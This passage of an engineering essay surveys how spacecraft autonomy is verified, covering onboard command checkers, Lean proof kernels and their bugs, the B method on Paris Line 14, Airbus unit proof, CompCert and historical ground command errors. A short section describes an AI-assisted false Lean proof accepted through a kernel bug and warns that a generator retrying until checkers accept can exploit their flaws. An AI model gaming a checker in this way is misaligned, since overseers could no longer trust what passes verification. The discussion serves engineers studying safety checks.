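LADEE's checker ran on the ground, but *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that would run on the satellite. The satellite would receive high-level requests, such as downloading an image, and expand each into as many as 11 commands. It would then have to fit these among the commands already scheduled.

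Scheduling a satellite's images well is a hard optimisation problem. Delaying one image, for example, changes where the satellite must point to take it, so the next turn may take longer. Mussot and colleagues think that proving a program safe would be very complex if the program were good enough to compete with planners on the ground. They therefore leave the program untrusted and have a small verifier accept or reject each command before it runs.

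They compare this with Java, whose programs travel between computers as bytecode, a set of instructions for a virtual machine. A bytecode verifier checks new bytecode before it runs, regardless of who wrote it. Similarly, a satellite team with a checker could replace the optimiser without proving the new one safe. This is a practical reason to keep a checker even when the current planner has an excellent record, since the team may later replace that planner.

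The verifier must be sound, meaning that every sequence it accepts is safe to execute, or at least as safe as one prepared on the ground. It should also be as complete as possible, meaning that it accepts as many safe sequences as it can, because a verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

Mussot and colleagues model each piece of equipment as a small state machine. The radio modulator, for instance, can be off, switching on, on or switching off, and the command to switch it on is valid only if the amplifier is already on. The rule for deleting files is harder to write because the memory may be off when the command arrives but must be on by the time the deletion begins. A verifier that required the memory to be on when the command arrives would be just as sound, but it would reject some safe sequences.

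The verifier simulates these machines and rejects the sequence if any condition fails. The researchers mostly worked on a version that steps through every cycle of the onboard computer, because its code is much simpler to review than code that could save time by skipping to the next moment when something changes.

Three pages of requirements became two pages in the modelling language, which engineers could compare with the requirements in one day. A program then translates the model into a few pages of Lustre, a language for control software, and a compiler turns that into several thousand lines of C. Formally verified Lustre compilers exist, but people still have to review the translation into Lustre, so the verifier does not yet have a complete proof of soundness. The design is promising and has been tested on the specification of a research platform.

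### Proof checkers and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians now rely on small checkers for results that nobody could verify by reading. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

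People or AI can find a Lean proof by any method, just as a planner can use any heuristic, because a relatively small program, the kernel, checks every step. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that several checkers accepted the proof, so nobody had to trust Claude or understand its argument.

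Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate run at the University of Waterloo in which both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

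Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron declined to judge the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. Sutherland lists this outcome separately from a rejection. A spacecraft checker could usefully make the same distinction, so that operators know whether a sequence breaks a rule or merely contains a command the checker doesn't recognise.

#### When the kernel was wrong

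The mathematicians had good reason to use several checkers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but both the Lean kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda accepted it.

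*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong. When the kernel simplified a certain kind of nested definition, it could drop an unused part before checking it. An invalid expression in that part made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Nanoda did check the unused part, but an unrelated bug let the same expression through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that aspect of the kernel's design.

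One checker shared the kernel's fault. Another had a different fault but failed on the same proof, as Knight and Leveson had warned could happen. Nanoda's developers had fixed its bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He would rather make the kernel smaller. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found several more kernel bugs, and that nanoda caught all of them. This weakens Paulson's objection, though these were bugs that people went looking for, not false proofs that anyone had believed. His preference for a smaller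 kernel still makes sense, because the first checker should stay simple even when there is a second.

Lean's developers have since added checkers with proofs of their own. As de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote con-leche under close supervision and proved that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still break that guarantee, so the team translated con-leche into Rust as con-ron and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Using both protects against a bug in either compiler.

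The Collatz case also differs from the usual reliability models, which assume that inputs arrive at random. A generator that keeps trying until every checker accepts will tend to find errors they all miss. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But a planner could exploit a checker's bug without intending to. If a checker mishandles sessions that cross midnight, and the planner keeps moving a rejected session until it passes, the session may well end up crossing midnight. A mission should therefore investigate why the checker rejected the earlier versions before flying the one that passed.

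### Wrong rules and complicated physics

Even a perfect checker can check the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. It is easy to write a Lean version that also allows zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it and someone would probably notice the mistake.

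A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version used a form of subtraction that gives zero whenever the true answer would be negative, so 3 + 3 counted as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement was true.

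Flight rules can be wrong in the same two ways. If someone enters Hyperion's limit as 9 minutes, the checker will reject normal sessions and the operators will soon notice, but if someone enters 90, the mistake will go unnoticed until Hyperion overheats. The Riemann hypothesis had the advantage of a short statement that many experts had studied, but a mission has dozens or hundreds of rules, and perhaps only a few people know the reason for each.

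Some rules also need more than a simple checker can calculate. Suppose that an instrument would eventually settle at 60°C if left on, and that its temperature after t minutes is

T(t) = 60 − (60 − T₀)e^(−t/20),

where T₀ is its temperature at the start. If the limit is 40°C, an instrument that starts at 10°C can stay on for 18.3 minutes. If it starts at 20°C because it is still warm from the last session, it reaches the limit after 13.9 minutes. A checker can evaluate this formula easily, but someone has to supply the 60 and the 20, and both may change with sunlight and with heat from neighbouring equipment. Once a checker models all of that, it is a simulator, and engineers can no longer plausibly claim that it might be perfect.

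Power and terrain raise similar problems. A battery's charge depends on its age and the angle of the solar panels, and predicting a rover's tilt requires a map of the ground and an estimate of how its wheels will slip. Mussot and colleagues leave the geometry of imaging out of their model and note that heavy simulations can run only on Earth. A mission can keep the onboard rule simple by choosing a limit that is safe in the worst case it expects. In the temperature example, a 13-minute limit would protect the instrument from either starting temperature, but it would also reject a safe 17-minute session from a cold start.

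## Cases where proof has replaced a later check

Railway and aircraft engineers have stopped running certain tests because they had already proved the software correct. This is the best evidence for the claim that an independent checker is redundant, since lives depended on the software and the results have been good. Whether it applies to a spacecraft planner depends on which tests the engineers dropped and which safeguards they kept.

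### Paris line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with no drivers, so software had to keep the trains apart. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how Matra Transport International developed the safety-critical part of this software with the B method. Engineers using B write a specification in mathematical notation, turn it into a program in small steps, and prove that each step preserves the specification.

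Engineers had learned the value of proof from SACEM, an earlier train control system in Paris. When they wrote a formal specification for its software and tried to prove that the software met it, they found about 20 design and coding errors, and the system went into service a year late.

A simplified example shows what the proofs involve. Suppose a track is divided into sections, and pos(t) is the section that train t is in. The safety condition is that no two trains share a section:

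pos(t) ≠ pos(u) whenever t ≠ u.

One operation moves train t into section s, provided that s is empty. The engineers have to prove that if no two trains share a section before the move, none do afterwards. This holds because only t has moved and no other train was in s. If the programmer forgets to test whether s is empty, the proof fails, so nobody has to think of a test in which two trains meet. The proof also covers any number of trains and sections.

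Line 14's software had 27,800 proof obligations, which are statements that engineers have to prove. They covered about 115,000 lines of B and the 86,000 lines of Ada produced from it. A proof tool proved about 92 percent of them automatically, and engineers guided it through the rest.

Matra then skipped unit tests, which run each component separately on chosen inputs and compare the results with that component's specification. The team still tested the software's functions, the integrated system and the trains on the track. None of these tests found a bug in the proved software, and nobody had found one in service by 2007, when line 14 was still running version 1.0. Engineers used the same process for an airport shuttle at Roissy. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) describes the result as correct by construction, with no unit tests.

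The Line 14 case supports the redundancy claim only for checks that a component meets its specification. Unit tests check this, and the proof had already established it. The equivalent for a planner is a check that its plans satisfy the domain model. Line 14's proofs did not remove the need to check whether the specification was right, and the later tests could still have exposed a mistake in it.

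#### The safeguards that stayed

The proofs covered only sequential code that nothing could interrupt. They left out timing and the basic system software, so they could not have ruled out a deadlock between threads like the one on Deep Space 1. They also applied to the B program, not to the machine code that the trains ran. The project therefore used two separately developed translators to turn B into Ada, so that an error in one would be noticed.

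The trains also had a coded processor, which stores each number in a form that reveals most corruption. In outline, it stores a value x as

A × x + S + D,

where A is a large constant, S is a signature that belongs to one variable, and D changes with every cycle of the program. To check the value, the system divides by A and looks at the remainder, which should be S + D.

For example, let A be 97, S be 5 and D be 1. A speed of 19 metres per second becomes 97 × 19 + 5 + 1 = 1,849, which leaves the correct remainder of 6 when divided by A. If a hardware fault changes 1,849 to 1,853, the remainder is 10, and the system puts the train into a safe state. A value from the wrong variable has the wrong S, and one left over from the previous cycle has the wrong D. In practice, A is far larger than 97, and a random error has roughly a one in A chance of leaving the correct remainder.

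A separate tool works out the expected signatures from the source program, so the coded processor can also catch some compiler errors, but it can't catch bad logic. If the program never tested whether a section was empty, the processor would compute an unsafe command with a correct signature. The proofs guarded against such errors but could not cover faults in translation and hardware, which the coded processor protected against.

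### Unit proof at Airbus

Aircraft manufacturers also need regulators to accept a proof in place of a test. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects following DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. It adds that since the DO-178B version appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a fatality to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. That is an excellent record for testing, but it excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong.

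Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests since 2002, and parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M rely on them. Airbus first had to get the certification authorities to approve this as an alternative to what DO-178B required. DO-178C, issued in late 2011, allows such proofs through its formal methods supplement, DO-333.

For each function in the program, an engineer specifies what must be true of its inputs (the precondition) and what must be true of its outputs (the postcondition). A tool then tries to prove that the code meets the postcondition whenever the precondition holds.

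When engineers rely on tests, DO-178 makes them measure which parts of the code the tests have run. That measurement makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 sets four other conditions:

- Engineers must prove every requirement they claim to have covered by proof, and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements must specify an output for every possible input condition.
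- The outputs must depend only on the inputs that the design intended.
- Someone must look for code that corresponds to no requirement. DO-333 specifies a review or a non-formal analysis for this, because no practical tool can find all such code.

The second condition is easy to overestimate. A requirement for Hyperion could specify what to do after any number of minutes without accounting for the instrument's starting temperature. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements.

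#### What the unit tests had also been checking

Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, point out that replacing unit tests with proof also removed a check on the compiler's output. The tests ran the compiled program on the real computer or something close to it, while a proof covers only the source code. Airbus therefore analyses the compiled code to confirm that the compiler preserved the proved properties.

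Unit proof also misses errors between functions. Suppose one function returns the number of minutes Hyperion has been on, and another compares that number with a limit of 1,140 seconds (19 minutes). Both functions could meet their own requirements, yet the program would accept a 40-minute session because 40 is less than 1,140. Souyris and colleagues were developing proofs for groups of functions to catch such errors. Airbus kept its integration tests, which also cover timing and hardware.

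Military Embedded Systems describes how engineers can make integration tests more useful when they have proved software written in the SPARK language. They first run the tests with the preconditions and postconditions compiled into the program, so that it checks them as it runs. They then repeat the tests without these checks and confirm that the outputs are the same. The proof replaces the unit tests, and the integration tests help to check the compiler.

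Even with the extra analysis, Airbus found that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, particularly because it could rerun the proofs automatically when the software changed. Dassault, another aircraft manufacturer, used formal tools to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred internal conditions in its flight control software. This is weaker evidence for dropping tests, because engineers had previously argued the point by hand and had never tested it.

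The Airbus case bears directly on the premise that a checker only tests whether a plan obeys the flight rules. A mission may build a checker for that purpose and later depend on it for something else. For instance, a checker that reads the finished commands also tests the scripts that expanded the plan. Before removing the checker, the mission should review the errors it has caught, because some may be unrelated to the planner.

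### Testing a verified compiler

Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that the output of most of its stages behaves the same way as the input. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared it with ordinary compilers.

The researchers used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs whose results the language fully defines. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

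Csmith found many errors in the other compilers' middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's, which had proofs. CompCert's wrong code came from parts without proofs, such as the stage that first interprets the C source. Its developers then extended the proofs to cover more of that stage. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

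One CompCert error came from the formal model of the processor. For a program with a lot of local data, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction had only 16 bits for this number, so the lowest value it could hold was −32,768. The model did not include that limit, so the proof could not detect the error. A simple range check in the assembler, the next program in the chain, caught it.

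CompCert's design also includes a checker. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage locations, and two values that the program needs at the same time can't share a register. Assigning values to registers well takes a search with complicated heuristics. Leroy proved that a small validator that checks the search's result is correct, and left the search itself unproved.

### Bugs around proved code

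A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on its data even when some of them crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, simulating network and disk faults, and looking for bugs they knew from other systems.

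| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and other resources | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had finished saving the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require a repeated request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal at the wrong moment could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
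| The protocols that keep the computers in agreement | 0 | None |

The zero is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement and the researchers spent more than eight months on the study. They also found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. But nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang, even though the connecting code and other interfaces amounted to only a few hundred lines. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs of this kind.

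One of the 11 bugs was in code generated from a proved function. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The list would have been correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function needed.

Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer ignored repeated requests. The proof still succeeded, which showed that the specification had never required the program to ignore them. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider this requirement part of the property they had claimed. A mission could test a planner's proof in the same way, by deleting the 19-minute limit from the domain model and rerunning the proof that the model enforces the flight rules. If the proof still succeeds, the formal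 version of the rules is missing the limit.

These were three research prototypes, so their bug counts are not a guide to how many bugs a flight system would have. The locations of the bugs are more informative and match what happened on EO-1, where problems came mostly from wrong assumptions about the spacecraft.

A proof of a design gives less protection than a proof of the code. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but programmers usually write the code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports errors in such programs and argues that the code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions. A proof of a planning algorithm likewise leaves room for errors in the planner's code.

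### Proofs for 123 libraries

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proof was practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI has since made such proof much cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

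OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to small test programs for software libraries and watches for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. The work took a few weeks, and a small proof checker verified the results. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

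These proofs apply to the compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Airbus's engineers would have to trust theirs if they didn't do their extra analysis. The proofs still depend on the assumptions that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system matches the real ones. They rule out crashes, memory errors and violations of the conditions that the test programs already checked, but not other bugs. For example, an image library could pass and still produce the wrong picture if no test condition checked for that.

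For a planner, a proof of this kind would show that the program never crashes on inputs within the limits, so engineers could stop running random tests for crashes on those inputs. They would still have to check the plans, because the proof would not show that the plans obey the 19-minute rule unless someone added the rule as a condition to prove.

Six weeks of use is also too short to judge these proofs by the bugs that turn up later. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but puts little trust in the label "formally verified", because people use it to mean many different things. The first question about a "verified planner" is therefore what its developers proved.

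### Whether a planner meets the same conditions

In each case, a proof can replace a check for the same property in the same piece of software. The last row of the table shows what this would mean for a planner with a complete proof of its code.

| Software | What engineers proved | Check that the proof can replace | What still needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | The program meets its B specification | Unit tests | Translation, timing, hardware and the specification |
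| Airbus | Each function meets its own requirements | Some unit tests | Compiler, calls between functions, timing and missing requirements |
| CompCert | Most stages preserve a program's behaviour | Tests of those stages | Unproved stages and the model of the processor |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 megabytes | Random tests of those programs for crashes | Correct results, larger inputs and the model of the computer |
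| A proved planner | Every plan satisfies the domain model | Checks of the plan against that model | Missing flight rules, expansion into commands and execution |

A mission whose planner obeys every flight rule could drop checks like the translated queries that tested Remote Agent's plans. It should be more careful about dropping checks like those generated for SCL on EO-1, because they used the spacecraft's actual state.

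No planner flown so far has had a complete proof. On Deep Space 1, model checking covered part of the executive but not the planner. EO-1's autonomy software had more than 100,000 lines of code, and Chien reports that its formal verification was limited to the generated SCL checks and static analysers, which search code for common programming errors. Size alone does not explain the lack of a complete proof, because the Perseverance rover's planner has about 56,000 lines, fewer than line 14's Ada program.

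#### Chien's four problems

Chien, who led much of the work on EO-1's planner, gives four reasons why formal methods are hard to apply to spacecraft autonomy.

To prove that a planner produces valid plans, engineers might need formal specifications of the domain model, the planning algorithm and what makes a plan valid. The mission already has the model, but someone has to write the other two mainly for the proof, and either could be wrong. Line 14's engineers avoided much of this extra work because they developed their program from its specification. A mission that wants to prove an existing planner correct would have to start from finished code.

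Spacecraft constraints are hard to represent formally because they mix yes-or-no conditions with geometry, continuous quantities such as battery charge, and times measured at different resolutions. Each of these is hard for formal tools to handle, and a spacecraft may need them all at once. Hyperion's time limit is easy to express, but a rule that keeps its camera away from the Sun requires knowing the spacecraft's orientation throughout a turn. Chien adds that practical problems are usually limited in size, so engineers don't need the most general kinds of logic. A mission could also prove that the planner enforces its simpler rules and check the others separately.

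Many formal tools search every possible case, which can make proofs intractable. If two threads each take 20 steps, the processor can interleave them in about 138 billion ways, and real programs take many more steps. Searching only some of the cases often finds bugs faster than testing, but it can't show that there are none. Tractability is mainly a problem for tools that enumerate cases. The proof about trains on a track needed no enumeration, and most of line 14's proofs worked by deduction. Premise 2 also requires a proof only that the planner never releases a bad plan, not that it always finds one.

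The last problem Chien raises is that formal methods need expertise that most missions can't expect to have available. When NASA analysed how threads interacted in the Curiosity rover's software, world-class specialists in formal methods did the work.

#### Testing has limits too

Chien argues that testing does not scale to complex autonomy either. The number of cases rises steeply as the software grows, and expert reviews take too much time. Tests can reveal bugs but can't prove that none remain. He cites 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code in the space shuttle's flight software, even after NASA had verified it extremely thoroughly. He also cites 0.2 at leading software companies and 1.4 in a broader survey. One survey of military systems found between 5 and 55.

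At the shuttle's defect rate, 100,000 lines of autonomy software would still contain about ten defects, or 140 at the rate in the broader survey. Most would probably never cause a planner to break a flight rule, but testers could not reliably identify the exceptions. Chien therefore remains optimistic about formal methods, even though every mission he reviewed relied mostly on testing and informal reviews.

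His account dates from 2022, and AI has weakened part of it. If Claude can prove properties of 239 compiled programs in a few weeks, a mission may no longer need a team of world-class specialists to write its proofs. It will still need people who understand the spacecraft well enough to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, say that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

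These are also the parts of a space mission that keep changing. Engineers could prove once that the planning engine enforces any model it is given, and that proof would still hold after a new flight rule was added. But each time the model or the rules changed, they would have to prove again that the model contains every flight rule. AI could make that quick, though only for rules that someone had written down.

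For the engine itself, a team could follow the approach used for CompCert's register allocator by leaving the search unproved and adding a small, proved final routine that tests every plan against the domain model before release. This would establish premise 2 without a proof of the whole planner. The easiest way to build a planner that needs no separate check against its model would then be to include that check in the planner.

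## Commands and conditions the planner does not control, and the cost of false rejections

Even a planner that checks every plan against its model controls only the commands it produces. Operators also send commands directly, change values in the spacecraft's memory and sometimes take manual control. Equipment can also age or fail after the planner has finished. A checker that tests each command just before it runs can catch some of these problems, so it may be worth keeping even if the planner never makes a mistake. But it can also reject safe commands, as EO-1's software did several times.

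### Three errors sent from the ground

#### Phobos 1

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 towards Mars on 7 July 1988. In late August, controllers sent it a large set of commands with one character missing, and the mistake switched off the system that controlled the spacecraft's orientation. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission*, the spacecraft then turned slowly, mainly under the pressure of the solar wind, until its solar panels no longer faced the Sun. It missed a scheduled contact on 2 September, and controllers gave up on it two months later.

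By some accounts, the command should have turned on a gamma-ray spectrometer. Because of the missing character, it instead started a program that engineers had used to test the orientation system on the ground, and its last step switched that system off. The engineers had run out of time to remove the program before launch.

Controllers were supposed to test commands on a prototype of the spacecraft's system before sending them, but the prototype was not running at the time, and they sent the commands anyway. They were also moving mission control from Crimea to a centre near Moscow. The Space Review also partly blames the loss on missing safeguards in the flight software.

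*Science* magazine attributed the accident to a controller's slip and "malignant bad luck". Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, blamed the design of the command language, because a simple slip could do so much damage. He argued that engineers should expect human error just as they expect noise on a radio link, which they protect against with error-detecting codes.

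For example, suppose every command is a three-digit code followed by a check digit, which is the last digit of the sum of the first three. Command 417 becomes 4172. If a controller leaves out the 1, the spacecraft receives 472 and takes the 2 as the check digit. Since 4 + 7 = 11, the check digit should be 1, and the spacecraft rejects the command. This works only if the check digit comes from the original command list. If ground software calculates it from what the controller typed, it will send 471, which the spacecraft will accept.

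A planner would not have made this typing error in its own commands, but it could not have stopped a controller from making it.

#### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a review board's preliminary report, traces the loss to an update more than a year earlier:

1. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point in an emergency. The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, and the operators entered the value with slightly different precision in each.
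2. The difference was too small to matter, but it showed up in a later readout of the memory, and the team set out to correct it. In June 2006, they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on the solar arrays' movement and corrupted the emergency antenna direction.
3. On 2 November, a command to move the arrays away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault protection treated the array as stuck and put the spacecraft into an emergency orientation.
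4. In that orientation, the Sun overheated one of the two batteries. The software mistook this for overcharging and cut off the charge too early on every orbit. The other battery could not supply enough power alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.
5. The corrupted antenna direction pointed away from Earth, so controllers could not find out what was wrong.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. A planner or a ground checker might well have accepted the November command, because both would probably have assumed that the array limits on board still worked. Error-correcting memory would not have helped, because the computer had stored exactly what the operators sent. The best time for a check was June, when someone could have read back the memory to see whether only the intended values had changed.

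NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff as it extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. Before dropping a check to save money, a mission should therefore find out whether the check also covers work that a smaller team now does less carefully.

#### Voyager 2

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The antenna's main beam is less than a degree wide, so NASA lost contact with the spacecraft, which was almost 20 billion kilometres away. NASA called the change inadvertent but did not explain in its announcements how the commands had passed review.

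A checker could look for this error without knowing how people wrote the commands. It would simulate the turn, work out where the antenna pointed afterwards, and measure the angle between that direction and Earth. This works only if the checker has the right position for Earth, which should come from a different file than the one used to write the commands.

Controllers used a large dish near Canberra to send Voyager 2 a correction at high power. The signal and reply took about 37 hours in total, and controllers regained contact on 4 August. If the correction had failed, the spacecraft would have reset its orientation on 15 October, as it is programmed to do several times a year.

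*Command Errors*, a guide to ground-system checks, lists wrong values for the direction of Earth among the errors that automatic fault detection can't handle. Voyager 2's regular reset still works after such an error because it doesn't have to detect the error first. Mars Global Surveyor's fault protection relied on a wrong diagnosis.

### Checking a command just before it runs

Just before a command runs, a prerequisite check tests whether the spacecraft is in the right state for it. On EO-1, for instance, SCL blocked the spacecraft from turning while the instrument covers were open. Ideally, the flight software makes this check itself, so that the check covers a planner's commands, a stored sequence and an operator's direct commands.

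NASA requires prerequisite checks for safety-critical commands. NASA's *SWE-134*, one of the agency's software engineering requirements, applies to safety-critical and mission-critical software and has 12 parts. Besides prerequisite checks, the software must:

- reject commands that arrive out of sequence, if running them in that order could cause a hazard
- require at least two independent actions from an operator who wants to override it
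- prevent any single software event or action from starting an identified hazard
- be able to put the system into a safe state.

If Phobos 1's engineers had identified the loss of orientation control as a hazard, the spacecraft would have failed the third of these tests, because one wrong command was enough to cause that loss. The accompanying instructions for software assurance staff would also have applied to Mars Global Surveyor. Staff who follow them confirm that someone has tested the values of any uplinked data that affect hazardous behaviour.

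The requirement makes no exception for commands from a planner, so a NASA mission that drops its ground checker because the planner obeys every flight rule would still need prerequisite checks for safety-critical commands. But this part of the requirement does not require these checks to be independent of the planner's model. Checks like those EO-1's team generated from CASPER's model could qualify, even though they would repeat the model's errors.

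*Command Errors* notes that many checks have the form "don't execute command X in condition Y". Finding command X in a file is trivial, but a ground system may be unable to determine whether condition Y will hold when the command runs. The guide therefore recommends a third result, besides pass and fail, to flag the check for follow-up by the team.

When an onboard checker can't determine whether a condition is met, there may be no time to consult anyone, so engineers have to decide in advance what it should do for each command. If it can't determine whether the covers are closed, it should probably reject a command to turn the spacecraft. If it can't determine whether Hyperion is on, it should still allow a command to switch Hyperion off, because rejecting that command could do more damage than allowing it.

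### Switching to a simple fallback

Prerequisite checks examine one command at a time, whereas runtime assurance monitors the system while it operates and takes control from a complex controller before the system gets into danger. A well-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody has proved safe, a simpler one that engineers can analyse thoroughly, and a monitor that switches control between them.

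The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always avoid danger. At each step, the monitor checks whether the system could leave this region before the next step and, if so, switches to the simple controller.

Take the instrument from the earlier temperature example, which would settle at 60°C if left on and must stay below 40°C. The simple controller just switches it off. Suppose that the monitor reads the temperature once a minute and that switching off takes two minutes, during which the instrument keeps heating. After a reading that passes, the instrument could then heat for three more minutes. If the reading is T, the temperature three minutes later will be

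60 − (60 − T)e^(−3/20).

This stays below 40°C only if T is below about 36.8°C, so the monitor has to switch the instrument off when it reaches 36.8°C.

Like EO-1's monitor for Hyperion's temperature, this design works even if the flight rule's time limit is wrong, and no matter who sent the turn-on command. But the margin means that the monitor would interrupt some safe sessions. If the instrument starts at 10°C, it reaches 36.8°C after about 15.3 minutes, so the monitor would interrupt a safe 17-minute session.

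The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a related system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot ahead of avoiding a collision, so it waits until almost the last moment to take over. Pilots would be less willing to leave it on if it often interrupted safe manoeuvres.

Runtime assurance also depends on the fallback being safe. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency orientation was meant to protect the spacecraft, but it exposed a battery to the Sun. Sometimes there may be no safe fallback. If a spacecraft stops its engine while braking into orbit around a planet, it may fly past and never return. Such manoeuvres need more checking in advance, because a monitor can do little once they have begun.

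### EO-1's four false alarms

Tran and colleagues describe four of EO-1's in-flight anomalies in detail. In every case, the autonomy software responded to a problem that didn't exist or didn't matter.

The first was on 1 April 2004, when EO-1 was supposed to take an image of Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copy it from the data recorder into memory, a step called bandstripping. One program would then detect snow, water, ice and land in the image, and an hour later another would detect clouds. If the results were interesting enough, the software would request more images from CASPER.

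Bandstripping worked, but a bug in the flight software's time code kept SCL from confirming it, so SCL treated the step as a failure. CASPER determined that the first program now had no valid input, but it had already locked that program into the schedule and sent it to SCL, and could no longer withdraw it. SCL tested the prerequisite and blocked the program. CASPER still had time to remove the second program from the schedule.

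The image was in memory, so the software refused two safe activities and processed nothing. Tran and colleagues present this as a success for the layered design, because SCL stopped an activity that CASPER had been too slow to cancel. Stopping it would have been right if the failure had been real. CASPER and SCL weren't independent here, since both relied on the same database record. The researchers suggest checking several records before concluding that a step has failed.

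On 15 July 2004, SCL's faulty test of the transceiver's voltage and current blocked the downlink described earlier. SCL then blocked the deletion of the images from the recorder because the downlink had not finished. This second block was sensible, because nobody had received those images yet. One wrong constraint can set off others that are working correctly, which makes the original mistake harder to find. The team removed the voltage and current constraint from SCL, with no real loss of protection.

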